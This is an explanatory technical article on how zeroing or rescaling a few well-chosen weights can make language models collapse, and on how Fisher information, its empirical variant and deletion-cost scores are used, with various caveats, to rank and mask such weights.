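# Small sets of weights with large effects in language models, and how Fisher information locates them

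## Weights, perturbations and measures of damage

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a large language model. Changing a few well-chosen weights can leave the model unable to write a coherent sentence, although random changes to the same number of weights, or to far more, usually do almost no damage.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, zeroed 3% of the weights in each matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Zeroing the 3% that a scoring rule ranked highest raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) on Arabic text from 6.8 to 127,208, while zeroing a random 3% raised it to 7.9. Some researchers look for such weights to shrink a model without breaking it, others to learn where in the network an ability comes from. Many of their scoring rules are based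 on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in a weight.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. Every token becomes a vector, which in Meta's Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each position in the list, such as the 2,100th, is a channel (or dimension) of the stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, an odd value that an early layer puts into a channel stays there until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector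 into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Each layer has an attention part and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Seven matrices hold nearly all of its weights:

| Matrix | Part | What it produces | Weights per layer in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | attention | a vector to compare with other tokens' keys | 16.8 million |
| Key | attention | the vector that queries are compared with | 4.2 million |
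| Value | attention | the content a token can pass on | 4.2 million |
| Output | attention | the attention result, added to the stream | 16.8 million |
| Gate | MLP | 14,336 numbers that switch neurons up or down | 58.7 million |
| Up | MLP | 14,336 numbers for the gate to act on | 58.7 million |
| Down | MLP | the MLP result, added to the stream | 58.7 million |

Attention moves information between tokens. The model compares the current token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_j$ of every token up to and including the current one, and turns the comparisons into shares:

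$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the gate numbers (after a nonlinear function) by the up numbers, and each of the 14,336 products is one neuron in the common sense of the word. The down matrix compresses them back to 4,096.

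The normalisation weights are another small group. Before each part of a layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each channel by its own weight. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this arrangement, called RMSNorm, for the LLaMA models. Llama-3-8B has only about 266,000 normalisation weights among its 8 billion, but each one scales a whole channel for every token.

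### Attention sinks

The attention shares $\alpha_j$ must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful. In most trained models, the surplus goes to the first token, whatever that token means; often it is a start-of-text marker with no content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named this the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They measured how the last token spread its attention, averaged over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. In every layer except the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of that attention.

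The sink forms on the first token because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to the first, which, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, never receives anything from the others through attention and so stays a fixed target. Its key vector is short, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that it lies at a small angle to the queries, so it acts much like a constant added to the comparison. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps tokens from mixing their contents too much. Models that had always seen a start marker in first place during training lost the sink when the researchers removed the marker, while models trained without one formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first. It remains unclear whether a sink only absorbs unneeded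 attention; *BOS Summary* (2026) points to recent work arguing that it also carries global information that shapes the output.

Removing the first token, which acts as the sink, also removes a large part of the denominator above, so the attention it had absorbed spreads over other tokens. Perturbing a few weights that shift this token's key vector can therefore change what every later token receives through attention.

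### Loss, gradient and perplexity

The loss $L$ measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the text's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of $L$, one per weight. If a weight $w_i$ has slope $g_i$, then changing it by a small amount $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g_i\delta$. A single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes, whereas removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take 8 billion runs for Llama-3-8B. But setting a large weight to zero is not a small change, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to its effect.

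Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 2. Scores depend on the text and on how the model cuts it into tokens: the undamaged LLaMA-2-7B scores 5.0 on the Korean text that Zhang and colleagues used and 17.1 on the Spanish, which is no sign that it is better at Korean. The useful comparison is between the same model on the same text, before and after.

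Perplexity can be compared with the size of the vocabulary. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens always gives the right one a probability of $1/V$, so its perplexity is exactly $V$. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000. At a perplexity of 127,208, the damaged model gave the right token, on (geometric) average, about a quarter of the probability that a uniform guess would have given it. Since the probabilities still add up to one, the damaged model did worse than a uniform guess by putting too much probability on wrong tokens.

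In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) silenced seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 3.85 million, thirty times the size of its vocabulary. It answered five simple questions, including one asking for the capital of France, with strings of backslashes.

These large perplexities can mislead in two ways. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a few very bad predictions can dominate it. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half nine times in ten, and $10^{-60}$ the tenth time, has a perplexity of about 1.9 million. The exponential also magnifies increases in loss. In the same study, silencing three neurons in Google's Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to $6.25\times10^{21}$, which corresponds to a rise in loss from 2.3 to about 50.

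Accuracy on multiple-choice tests can err in the other direction and hide a collapse. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified single weights that are critical to a model, called super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set published super weights to zero. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test scores whichever of four fixed answers has the highest probability under the model, and all four can become extremely improbable while their order stays mostly the same.

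### Ways to disturb a weight

"Perturbing" a weight covers several different operations. Zeroing it is the most common. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, instead replaced each chosen weight by the average of the unchosen weights in the same matrix. In a large weight matrix, positive and negative values nearly cancel, so this average tends to lie close to zero and the two operations come to much the same thing. Noise is different, because the experimenter and not the weight decides how big the change is. Rescaling multiplies a weight or a neuron's value by some factor, and it gives the clearest evidence that the choice of operation matters. Qin and colleagues multiplied the values of the same few neurons by a range of factors and recorded perplexity each time:

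| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (7 neurons) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

A test that only halved these neurons would have suggested that they hardly matter. Damage also doesn't simply grow with distance from the original value, since multiplying a neuron by −1 moves it twice as far as zeroing does but causes far less damage. Possibly the network depends on these values being large and less on their sign, but the table alone is not enough to establish this.

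Removing a normalisation weight can mean either setting it to 0 or resetting it to 1, its value at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues reset one such weight, for channel 2,100 in an early layer of LLaMA-2-13B, to its initial value, and perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by ten instead raised perplexity to 4,363. The 2023 paper on the core linguistic region reports the same figures and adds that perturbing the weight for the same channel one layer earlier did not affect the output.

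### What a percentage counts

Published results also differ in what they perturb, which makes their headline figures hard to compare. A single weight is one entry in a matrix. An MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights in each of the gate, up and down matrices, or 12,288 in total. A channel of that model's residual stream corresponds to a row or column of every matrix in every layer, about 1.7 million weights. A paper could describe a change to any of these as a change to "a single unit". In models that route each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts, the unit can be larger still. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* removes whole experts.

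The word "neuron" has no fixed meaning. Qin and colleagues report that masking 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons causes Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, to collapse. By the common definition, the model has about 2.4 million neurons, with 29,568 MLP neurons in each of its 80 layers. The paper does not explain why its count is more than four hundred times larger. The collapse is still real, but the fraction of neurons masked depends heavily on how they are counted.

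A share of 0.001% is one weight in 100,000, or 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Yu and colleagues note that 0.01% means hundreds of thousands of weights in a model with billions. The 3% that Zhang and colleagues zeroed is roughly 200 million weights. It also matters whether the share applies to the whole model or to each matrix. Wu and colleagues set it per matrix and tried values up to 0.005%. For Llama-3-8B they report results at 0.003%, which allows about 500 weights in one query matrix and about 210,000 over all layers, before they exclude those that also matter for general text. "Extremely sparse" is a fair description of such a set, but the set is still much larger than a single weight.

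### The random control

If a model gets worse after a researcher zeroes 80,000 high-scoring weights, that alone is no evidence for the score, because zeroing any 80,000 weights might have done the same. At a minimum, the researcher needs a second run that disturbs the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same way. Similar damage in both runs would mean that the number of weights explains it, but if the random set does almost nothing, the choice of weights must matter. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison and found that random sets of the same size had virtually no effect.

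But random damage is not always negligible. In the Arabic test on LLaMA-2-7B, zeroing the lowest-scoring 3% of weights left perplexity at 6.772, against 6.771 for the intact model, while zeroing a random 3% raised it to 7.895, because a random draw includes some important weights. The damage can also vary widely between draws. Qin and colleagues repeated their random masking 100 times. When they masked 10 neurons in the up matrices of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity stayed at 17.92 with a standard deviation of 0.008. With 1,000 neurons, the mean was 113 and the standard deviation 191. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a spread that wide means that some draws did far more damage than most. A single draw may therefore be unrepresentative, so the random control needs repeats and a reported spread.

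A random set of equal size is only a minimal control, because high-scoring weights differ from random ones in more than their score. They may be larger, so that zeroing them is a bigger change, or they may be concentrated in a few rows or in particular matrices. Zhang and colleagues drew their random 3% separately from each matrix, which controls for differences between matrices but not for size or concentration in rows. There is some evidence that size alone does not explain the damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* selected weights by magnitude in five further models, and removing them had no measurable effect. However, these were not the five models in which removing published super weights had caused collapse. A tighter test would compare the effect of zeroing one model's critical weights with that of zeroing equally large weights in the same matrix.

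## Fisher information as a measure of a weight's influence

A weight's effect on the output depends on the inputs it multiplies as well as its size, so size alone is a poor guide to which weights matter. A large weight hardly changes the output if its inputs are always near zero. Fisher information takes those inputs into account. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1922 to measure how much information an observation gives about an unknown quantity.

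### Squared slopes and changed predictions

Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the next token $y$ after the context $x$. Each weight has a slope for each possible token,

$$s_i = \frac{\partial \log p_w(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}.$$

Raising a weight may make "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, so the slope is positive for one token and negative for the other. The Fisher information of $w_i$ is the average of the squared slope, where the contexts come from some text and the next tokens come from the model's own predictions:

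$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s_i^2\big]$$

Without the square, the average would always be zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so $\sum_y p_w s_i = \sum_y \partial p_w/\partial w_i = 0$. Each pair of weights $i$ and $j$ also has an entry $F_{ij}$, the average of $s_i s_j$. Together, these entries form the Fisher information matrix $F$.

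The matrix is useful because it predicts how much a small change $d$ to the weights alters the model's output. The usual measure of that alteration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_y p_w(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_{w+d}(y\mid x)},$$

which is the log-probability that tokens drawn from the old model lose, on average, under the new one. It is zero when the two models make the same predictions. To find its value for a small $d$, expand the new log-probability around the old weights:

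$$\log p_{w+d} \approx \log p_w + s^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top(\nabla^2\log p_w)\,d$$

Substituting this into $D$ leaves $-d^\top\mathbb{E}[s] - \tfrac12 d^\top\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p_w]\,d$. The first term is zero because the average slope is zero. For the second, differentiating the logarithm twice gives $\nabla^2\log p_w = \nabla^2 p_w/p_w - ss^\top$. Averaged over the model's own outputs, $\nabla^2 p_w/p_w$ becomes the second derivative of a sum that always equals one, so it vanishes too. Only $-\mathbb{E}[ss^\top] = -F$ remains, and therefore

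$$D \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F\, d.$$

*Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for this result. The main ones are that the probabilities are smooth in the weights and that no outcome becomes possible or impossible as the weights change. A language model meets the second condition because it gives every token in a finite vocabulary some positive probability. The main restriction is that $d$ must be small, and the derivation doesn't show how small.

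If only weight $i$ changes, by $d_i$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 F_{ii}d_i^2$, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence. This holds even if the model is poorly trained, and the calculation doesn't use correct answers.

### From predictions to loss

Experiments on critical weights usually report perplexity or accuracy, which depend on the tokens that really occur in a text. For these, the quantity to expand is the loss:

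$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H\, d$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which are the rates at which each slope changes as each weight moves. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the Hessian term remains. If the gradient were not zero, a small step against it would lower the loss further.

Wu and colleagues apply this argument to language models. They reason that the gradient is nearly zero late in training, so the Hessian determines how the loss responds to small perturbations. But that minimum is for the training text, and they compute their scores on theory-of-mind stories. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on general text to be at a minimum for those stories. Ignoring the gradient is therefore a substantial assumption, because unless the gradient term is exactly zero, it dominates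 the Hessian term for a small enough change.

The next step is to replace the Hessian, which is expensive, by the Fisher matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out how the two are related. Write $f_m$ for the raw score the network computes for token $m$, before it converts the scores into probabilities $p_m$. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

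$$H = F + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m \big(p_m - \mathbf{1}[y=m]\big)\,\nabla^2 f_m\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=m]$ is 1 if $m$ is the token that actually came next and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is the prediction error for that token. The second part disappears if the raw scores are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. It also disappears if the model predicts every token with certainty, which no language model does on ordinary text. Otherwise, it disappears only if the errors cancel on average because each token follows a given context exactly as often as the model predicts. Training pushes a model towards this state, but how close it gets has to be measured.

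Researchers dispute whether trained networks match their data closely enough for the approximation to hold. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that every training example has one fixed label. To match the data exactly, a model would have to give each label a probability of one, which a network that computes probabilities in the usual way can do only if its weights grow without limit. They conclude that the approximation is invalid for any network in actual use. Their argument rules out exact equality but does not bound the gap, and a small gap would do little harm.

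Measurements of the gap disagree. They compare the Hessian with the covariance of the gradient across training examples, which near a minimum is roughly the average products of slopes computed with the real labels. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports that the two were almost proportional in trained fully connected networks, with correlations of up to 0.999. Zhang, Yang and Tu instead found that, within a fully connected layer, the diagonal entries of the covariance grow as a power of the Hessian's, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was above 1 for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

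The networks in these tests are far smaller than language models. If this power law also held for language models, it would not change the ranking of weights within a layer, because raising positive numbers to a power preserves their order. But the exponents differ between layers, so it could change a ranking over the whole model.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, or 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Size has been a problem since the method began. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) already called the Hessian of their network enormous, and it had about 6.5 million entries for some 2,600 weights. Almost everyone therefore keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight and can be computed by adding up squared gradients, without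 building the full matrix.

Writing out the divergence shows what this leaves out:

$$d^\top F d = \sum_i F_{ii}\,d_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}F_{ij}\,d_i d_j$$

The second sum contains the interactions between weights. Suppose that $k$ weights affect the predictions in the same way, so that every entry of the Fisher matrix for these weights equals $a$. Changing each weight by $\delta$ causes a divergence of $\tfrac12 a k^2\delta^2$, but the diagonal alone gives an estimate of $\tfrac12 a k\delta^2$. For a thousand such weights, the estimate is a thousand times too low. If half of the weights move up by $\delta$ and the other half move down by $\delta$, the true effect is zero and the estimate is too high. Real weights rarely have such identical effects, but an experiment that zeroes 200,000 weights involves about 20 billion pairs, and adding up individual scores ignores all of their interactions.

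Unlike the full matrix, the diagonal also depends on how the network is parameterized, as *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) notes. In an attention head, for example, the value and output matrices act one after the other with no nonlinear function in between, so one could rotate the value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing what the model computes. The full expression $d^\top F d$ would still assign the same divergence to the same change in the model's behaviour. But the weights and their diagonal entries would be different, and the sum of those entries over a change would generally differ too. Whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few single weights therefore depends partly on the parameterization that training produced.

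### The cost of deleting a weight

Fisher information measures the response to a change of a given size. But setting a weight to zero changes it by its own size, $d_i = -w_i$, and putting this into the one-weight formula gives

$$\text{deletion cost} \approx \tfrac12\, F_{ii}\, w_i^2.$$

Le Cun and colleagues derived the same formula from the loss, with the Hessian's diagonal entry in place of $F_{ii}$. They ignored interactions between weights and every term beyond the quadratic, and they deleted weights only after training had converged so that they could drop the gradient term. They used squared error as the loss and showed that computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient. They also mentioned a simpler variant that leaves out the second derivatives of the network's nonlinear functions, so it never gives a negative value. This variant follows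 the same idea as the first part of the split above, the part that equals the Fisher matrix.

"Optimal Brain Damage" tested the formula on a network with 2,578 weights that read handwritten digits. It deleted weights in order of their predicted effect on the error, smallest first, and compared the actual increase in error with the sum of the predictions. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the actual error rose faster, which the paper attributes to interactions between weights and to higher-order terms that matter once larger weights are deleted. Deleting weights in this order raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

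This is decent evidence that the formula works for weights with low scores. Experiments that look for critical weights deal with high scores, where the formula has much less support. The rescaling experiment of Qin and colleagues shows how badly it can fail there. Rescaling a neuron's value amounts to rescaling a group of weights, so if the loss were quadratic, zeroing the seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would raise it four times as much as halving them. Halving them raised the loss by 0.09, which predicts a rise of about 0.4 for zeroing, but the actual rise was 13.5. High scores may still pick out the right weights in such a case, but they don't reliably predict how much the loss will rise.

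A small example shows that Fisher information and deletion cost can rank weights in opposite orders. Take a logistic model without a bias term, which predicts one of two outcomes with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Let the inputs be $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, and the weights $w_1 = 0.01$ and $w_2 = 5$. Then $z = 0.53$ and $p \approx 0.63$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w_i$ is $(1-p)x_i$ if the outcome occurs and $-p\,x_i$ if it does not. Averaging the squares of these slopes, weighted by their probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, gives $F_{ii} = p(1-p)\,x_i^2 \approx 0.233\,x_i^2$.

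| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.1 |
| Value of the weight | 0.01 | 5 |
| Fisher information | 2.10 | 0.0023 |
| Divergence after adding 0.1 to the weight | 0.0105 | 0.000012 |
| Deletion cost | 0.0001 | 0.029 |

Adding 0.1 to the first weight moves the predicted probability from 0.63 to 0.70, while adding 0.1 to the second moves it by about 0.002. The first weight's Fisher information is 900 times the second's. But deleting the first weight changes its value by only 0.01 and barely affects the prediction, while deleting the second lowers the predicted probability to 0.51. For the second deletion, the Fisher approximation gives a divergence of 0.029, close to the exact value of 0.030.

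Fisher information suits perturbations that add noise of the same size to every weight, while the deletion cost suits setting weights to zero. Wu and colleagues rank weights by the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix alone, then replace the selected weights with an average that is usually close to zero. The deletion cost would have matched this replacement better, and they may have selected sensitive weights that were already so small that replacing them changed little.

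Deletion cost also has the advantage of staying the same when weights are rescaled without changing the model's output. In the MLP of a Llama model, for example, one can multiply the weights in the up matrix that feed a neuron by 10 and divide the weights in the down matrix that multiply its output by 10. The Fisher values of the first group fall by a factor of 100 and those of the second rise by the same factor, so a ranking by Fisher information changes although the model behaves exactly as before. The deletion costs stay the same because the squared weights change by the opposite factors.

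The logistic model also shows how weights interact. The predicted effects of deleting each weight alone add up to 0.0293, but the full matrix gives 0.0328 for deleting both. The difference, 0.0035, is more than thirty times the predicted effect of deleting the first weight alone. Deleting the second weight and raising the first by 0.167 would leave the model's prediction for this input unchanged. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) uses this kind of compensation in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion using the full matrix of second derivatives. If the Fisher matrix is used instead, the predicted effect of a deletion after this adjustment is $w_i^2/(2[F^{-1}]_{ii})$, which reduces to $\tfrac12F_{ii}w_i^2$ when $F$ is diagonal.

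*Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* reports that Optimal Brain Damage, which uses only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, often removes the wrong weights. On a small network trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true), only the method that uses the complete matrix deleted the correct weights every time. XOR is a demanding case for a diagonal method because its answer depends entirely on how the two inputs combine.

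### Labels from the model or from the data

The definition of Fisher information draws the next token from the model's predictions. Most programs instead use the token that really follows in the text, which yields the empirical Fisher:

$$\hat F_{ii} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial\log p_w(y_n\mid x_n)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

The true and empirical Fisher information can differ greatly. Suppose a model has two possible outcomes and gives the actual one probability $q$. With respect to the raw score $z$, the true Fisher information is $q(1-q)$ and the empirical value is $(1-q)^2$. If the model is right and 99% sure, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001. If it is wrong and just as sure, they are 0.0099 and 0.98. The empirical value is 99 times too small in the first case and 99 times too large in the second, so examples that surprise the model dominate the average. Averaged over many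 examples, the two agree if outcomes occur as often as the model predicts, the same condition under which the Fisher matrix could replace the Hessian.

Kunstner and colleagues stress that the "empirical" Fisher, despite its name, is not an estimate of the Fisher information from a sample, because its labels do not come from the model's distribution. But many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses it for an estimate whose labels do come from the model. Readers can therefore tell which one a paper uses only from its formula. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, trace limitations of some earlier work to confusion between the Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the covariance of the gradients.

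Researchers usually defend ignoring the distinction by arguing that it stops mattering once a model is well trained. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argued that the gradient covariance is close to the Hessian when the weights are near their true values. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, apply this argument to BERT, an early language model from Google. Wu and colleagues state that the Hessian is approximately the Fisher matrix, which is approximately the empirical Fisher.

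Kunstner and colleagues reply that, besides being near a minimum, the model must be able to represent the true distribution of the data, and there must be enough data to determine that distribution. They fitted logistic regressions to data that violated the model's assumptions and found that the empirical Fisher could be arbitrarily wrong, even at the minimum and with a large sample. These models still classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions held, so high accuracy does not show that the empirical Fisher is reliable. Kunstner and colleagues also describe a failure in networks large enough to fit every training label, where the empirical Fisher approaches zero along with each example's gradient but the Hessian generally does not. A language model in its first pass over trillions of words is far from that point, but one fine-tuned for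 many rounds on a few hundred examples, and then scored on the same examples, could well reach it.

Saving computation is a weak reason to use the empirical Fisher information instead of the true one. Computing the true value exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible label, which for LLaMA-2 would mean 32,000 gradients per token. But Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing a single label from the model's predictions gives an estimate that is correct on average and takes no more computation than the empirical version. In a language model, this means running the text through the network, drawing one token at each position, and computing the gradient as if the drawn tokens had been the real ones.

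Later authors mostly defend the empirical version by giving it a different purpose. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, calls the correct label a logical choice because it matters most for the loss. Pang and colleagues describe their scores as measuring the sensitivity of the observed data's log-likelihood. This description is fair, because when a weight moves by a small $\delta$, the average squared change in an example's log-probability is $\hat F_{ii}\delta^2$. But this quantity has little to do with curvature. A weight can score highly because raising it helps half of the examples and hurts the other half equally, and a small change to such a weight barely changes the average loss.

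In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the case against using the empirical Fisher in optimisation but note that it remains popular as a measure of importance. In six settings, including pruning an image classifier and merging language models, scores based on it beat baselines that did not use Fisher information. They used the empirical Fisher as their standard and did not compare it with the true Fisher, so their results show that the score is useful but not that the choice of labels is harmless.

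van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, did make that comparison. He trained networks on several tasks in a row and used Fisher information to hold back changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On an easy set of digit images, all versions reached about 99%. On small colour photographs, average accuracy over 30 runs was:

| How the scores were computed | Accuracy | Standard error |
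|---|---|---|
| Exactly, on all training examples | 84.9% | 0.65 |
| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.6% | 0.72 |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.8% | 0.72 |
| Real labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 0.77 |
| Real labels, squared after summing each batch of 128 | 83.4% | 0.66 |
| No Fisher information | 69.5% | 1.34 |

He recommends computing the scores exactly, even if that means using fewer examples. The order of the results supports him, but the evidence is weak because, if the runs are independent, the 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Using some version of the score, rather than none, improved the result by around 14 points.

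When very few weights are selected, the amount of data may matter as much as the choice of labels. Sharma and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher for BERT on a large body of Wikipedia text and again on random parts of it. With 1% of the text, the scores of the top 5% of weights had an average correlation of 0.92 with the scores from the full text, and those of the top 0.25% had an average correlation of 0.84. With 0.1% of the text, these correlations fell to 0.76 and 0.29. Wu and colleagues select a far smaller share of weights than 0.25%, so their scores might differ on a second set of stories.

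### Squaring before or after averaging

Many programs compute Fisher information differently from its definition, which squares each example's slope and then averages the squares. Standard libraries process examples in batches and return only the average slope of each batch, so these programs square that average instead. Van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular libraries for continual learning and suspects it is the most common method in that field.

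Averaging the squared slopes can rank weights differently from squaring the average slope. Suppose four examples give one weight the slopes $1, -1, 1, -1$ and another weight the slope $0.5$ each time. Averaging the squares gives 1 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Squaring the averages gives 0 and 0.25, which ranks the second weight higher.

If the slope of the loss with respect to a weight has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across independent examples, the expected average of the squared slopes is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. If the slopes are averaged over a batch of $B$ examples before squaring, the expected value is $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. Batching therefore divides the variance term by $B$ and leaves the mean term unchanged. At a minimum of the loss, the mean slope over the data is zero, so treating the entire dataset as one batch would give every weight a score of zero.

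If the labels are sampled from the model, squaring the average slope over a batch and multiplying by the batch size $B$ gives the right expected value. This works because the slope then has a mean of zero for every input, so the products of slopes from different examples average to zero. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, estimates Fisher information this way, using responses sampled from the model. But the average slope in a large batch is roughly normally distributed, so an estimate from one batch has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the true value. Making the batch larger does not reduce this noise, so one has to average over many batches.

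The correction doesn't work with real labels, because the same multiplication makes the expected score $B\mu^2+\sigma^2$, which inflates the scores of weights whose slopes agree across examples. The problem can arise even in a batch of one text, since a text contains many tokens. Pang and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response before taking the slope and squaring it, so they treat each response as one unit. Squaring the slope for each token separately would give different scores from the same model and data.

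Whether gradients are squared before or after summing may matter less in practice than the algebra suggests. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of squared batch gradients during training. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes this average as motivated by the diagonal of the empirical Fisher but not equivalent to it. Li and colleagues used the average in place of the Fisher diagonal, without extra computation, and found that it performed about as well, though slightly worse in pruning. In a separate test on a sequence of image tasks, squaring each example's gradient before summing gave an accuracy of 76.0%, and squaring the sum gave 75.4%. None of their tests perturbed a tiny set of top-ranked weights in a large language model, where a few changes in the ranking could determine which weights a researcher perturbs.

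## From scores to a mask of selected weights

A mask assigns a one to each weight that the researcher will perturb, protect or train, and a zero to every other weight. Turning Fisher scores into a mask involves several choices, so two researchers who both take "the top 0.003% by Fisher information" can select very different weights.

### The procedure

Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, built masks to choose which weights to train, while Wu and colleagues built them to choose which weights to disturb. Both follow roughly these steps:

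1. Choose $N$ texts as calibration data, such as stories that call on one ability or ordinary web pages for language in general.
2. Choose which tokens count in the loss.
3. Run the model on one text, compute the slope $g_i$ of the loss for every weight, and add $g_i^2$ to that weight's running total. Do this for every text, then divide the totals by $N$.
4. Rank the weights by the result, either within each matrix or over the whole model.
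5. Set a budget $\kappa$, the share of weights to select.
6. Give the top share $\kappa$ of each ranking a one and all other weights a zero.

The calibration data largely determine what the selected weights are important for. Wu and colleagues wrote their calibration stories to the same pattern as their test stories, so a weight could score highly because it helps with that pattern rather than with the reasoning. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) avoid collecting text by giving the model random tokens, letting it continue from them, and computing scores on the output. This works for finding weights that matter in general, but it cannot target one ability.

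Sung and colleagues report that a fairly small number of examples gives a reliable mask, but this may not hold for masks that select a much smaller share of the weights. One of their typical masks covered 0.5% of a version of BERT with 330 million weights, or about 1.65 million weights. Wu's team selected a share more than 160 times smaller in Llama-3-8B, and measurements on BERT by Sharma and colleagues suggest that rankings become less stable towards the top. Sung and colleagues also found that the true and the empirical Fisher worked about equally well. They judged this by how well the model trained afterwards, so the two versions may still select different weights.

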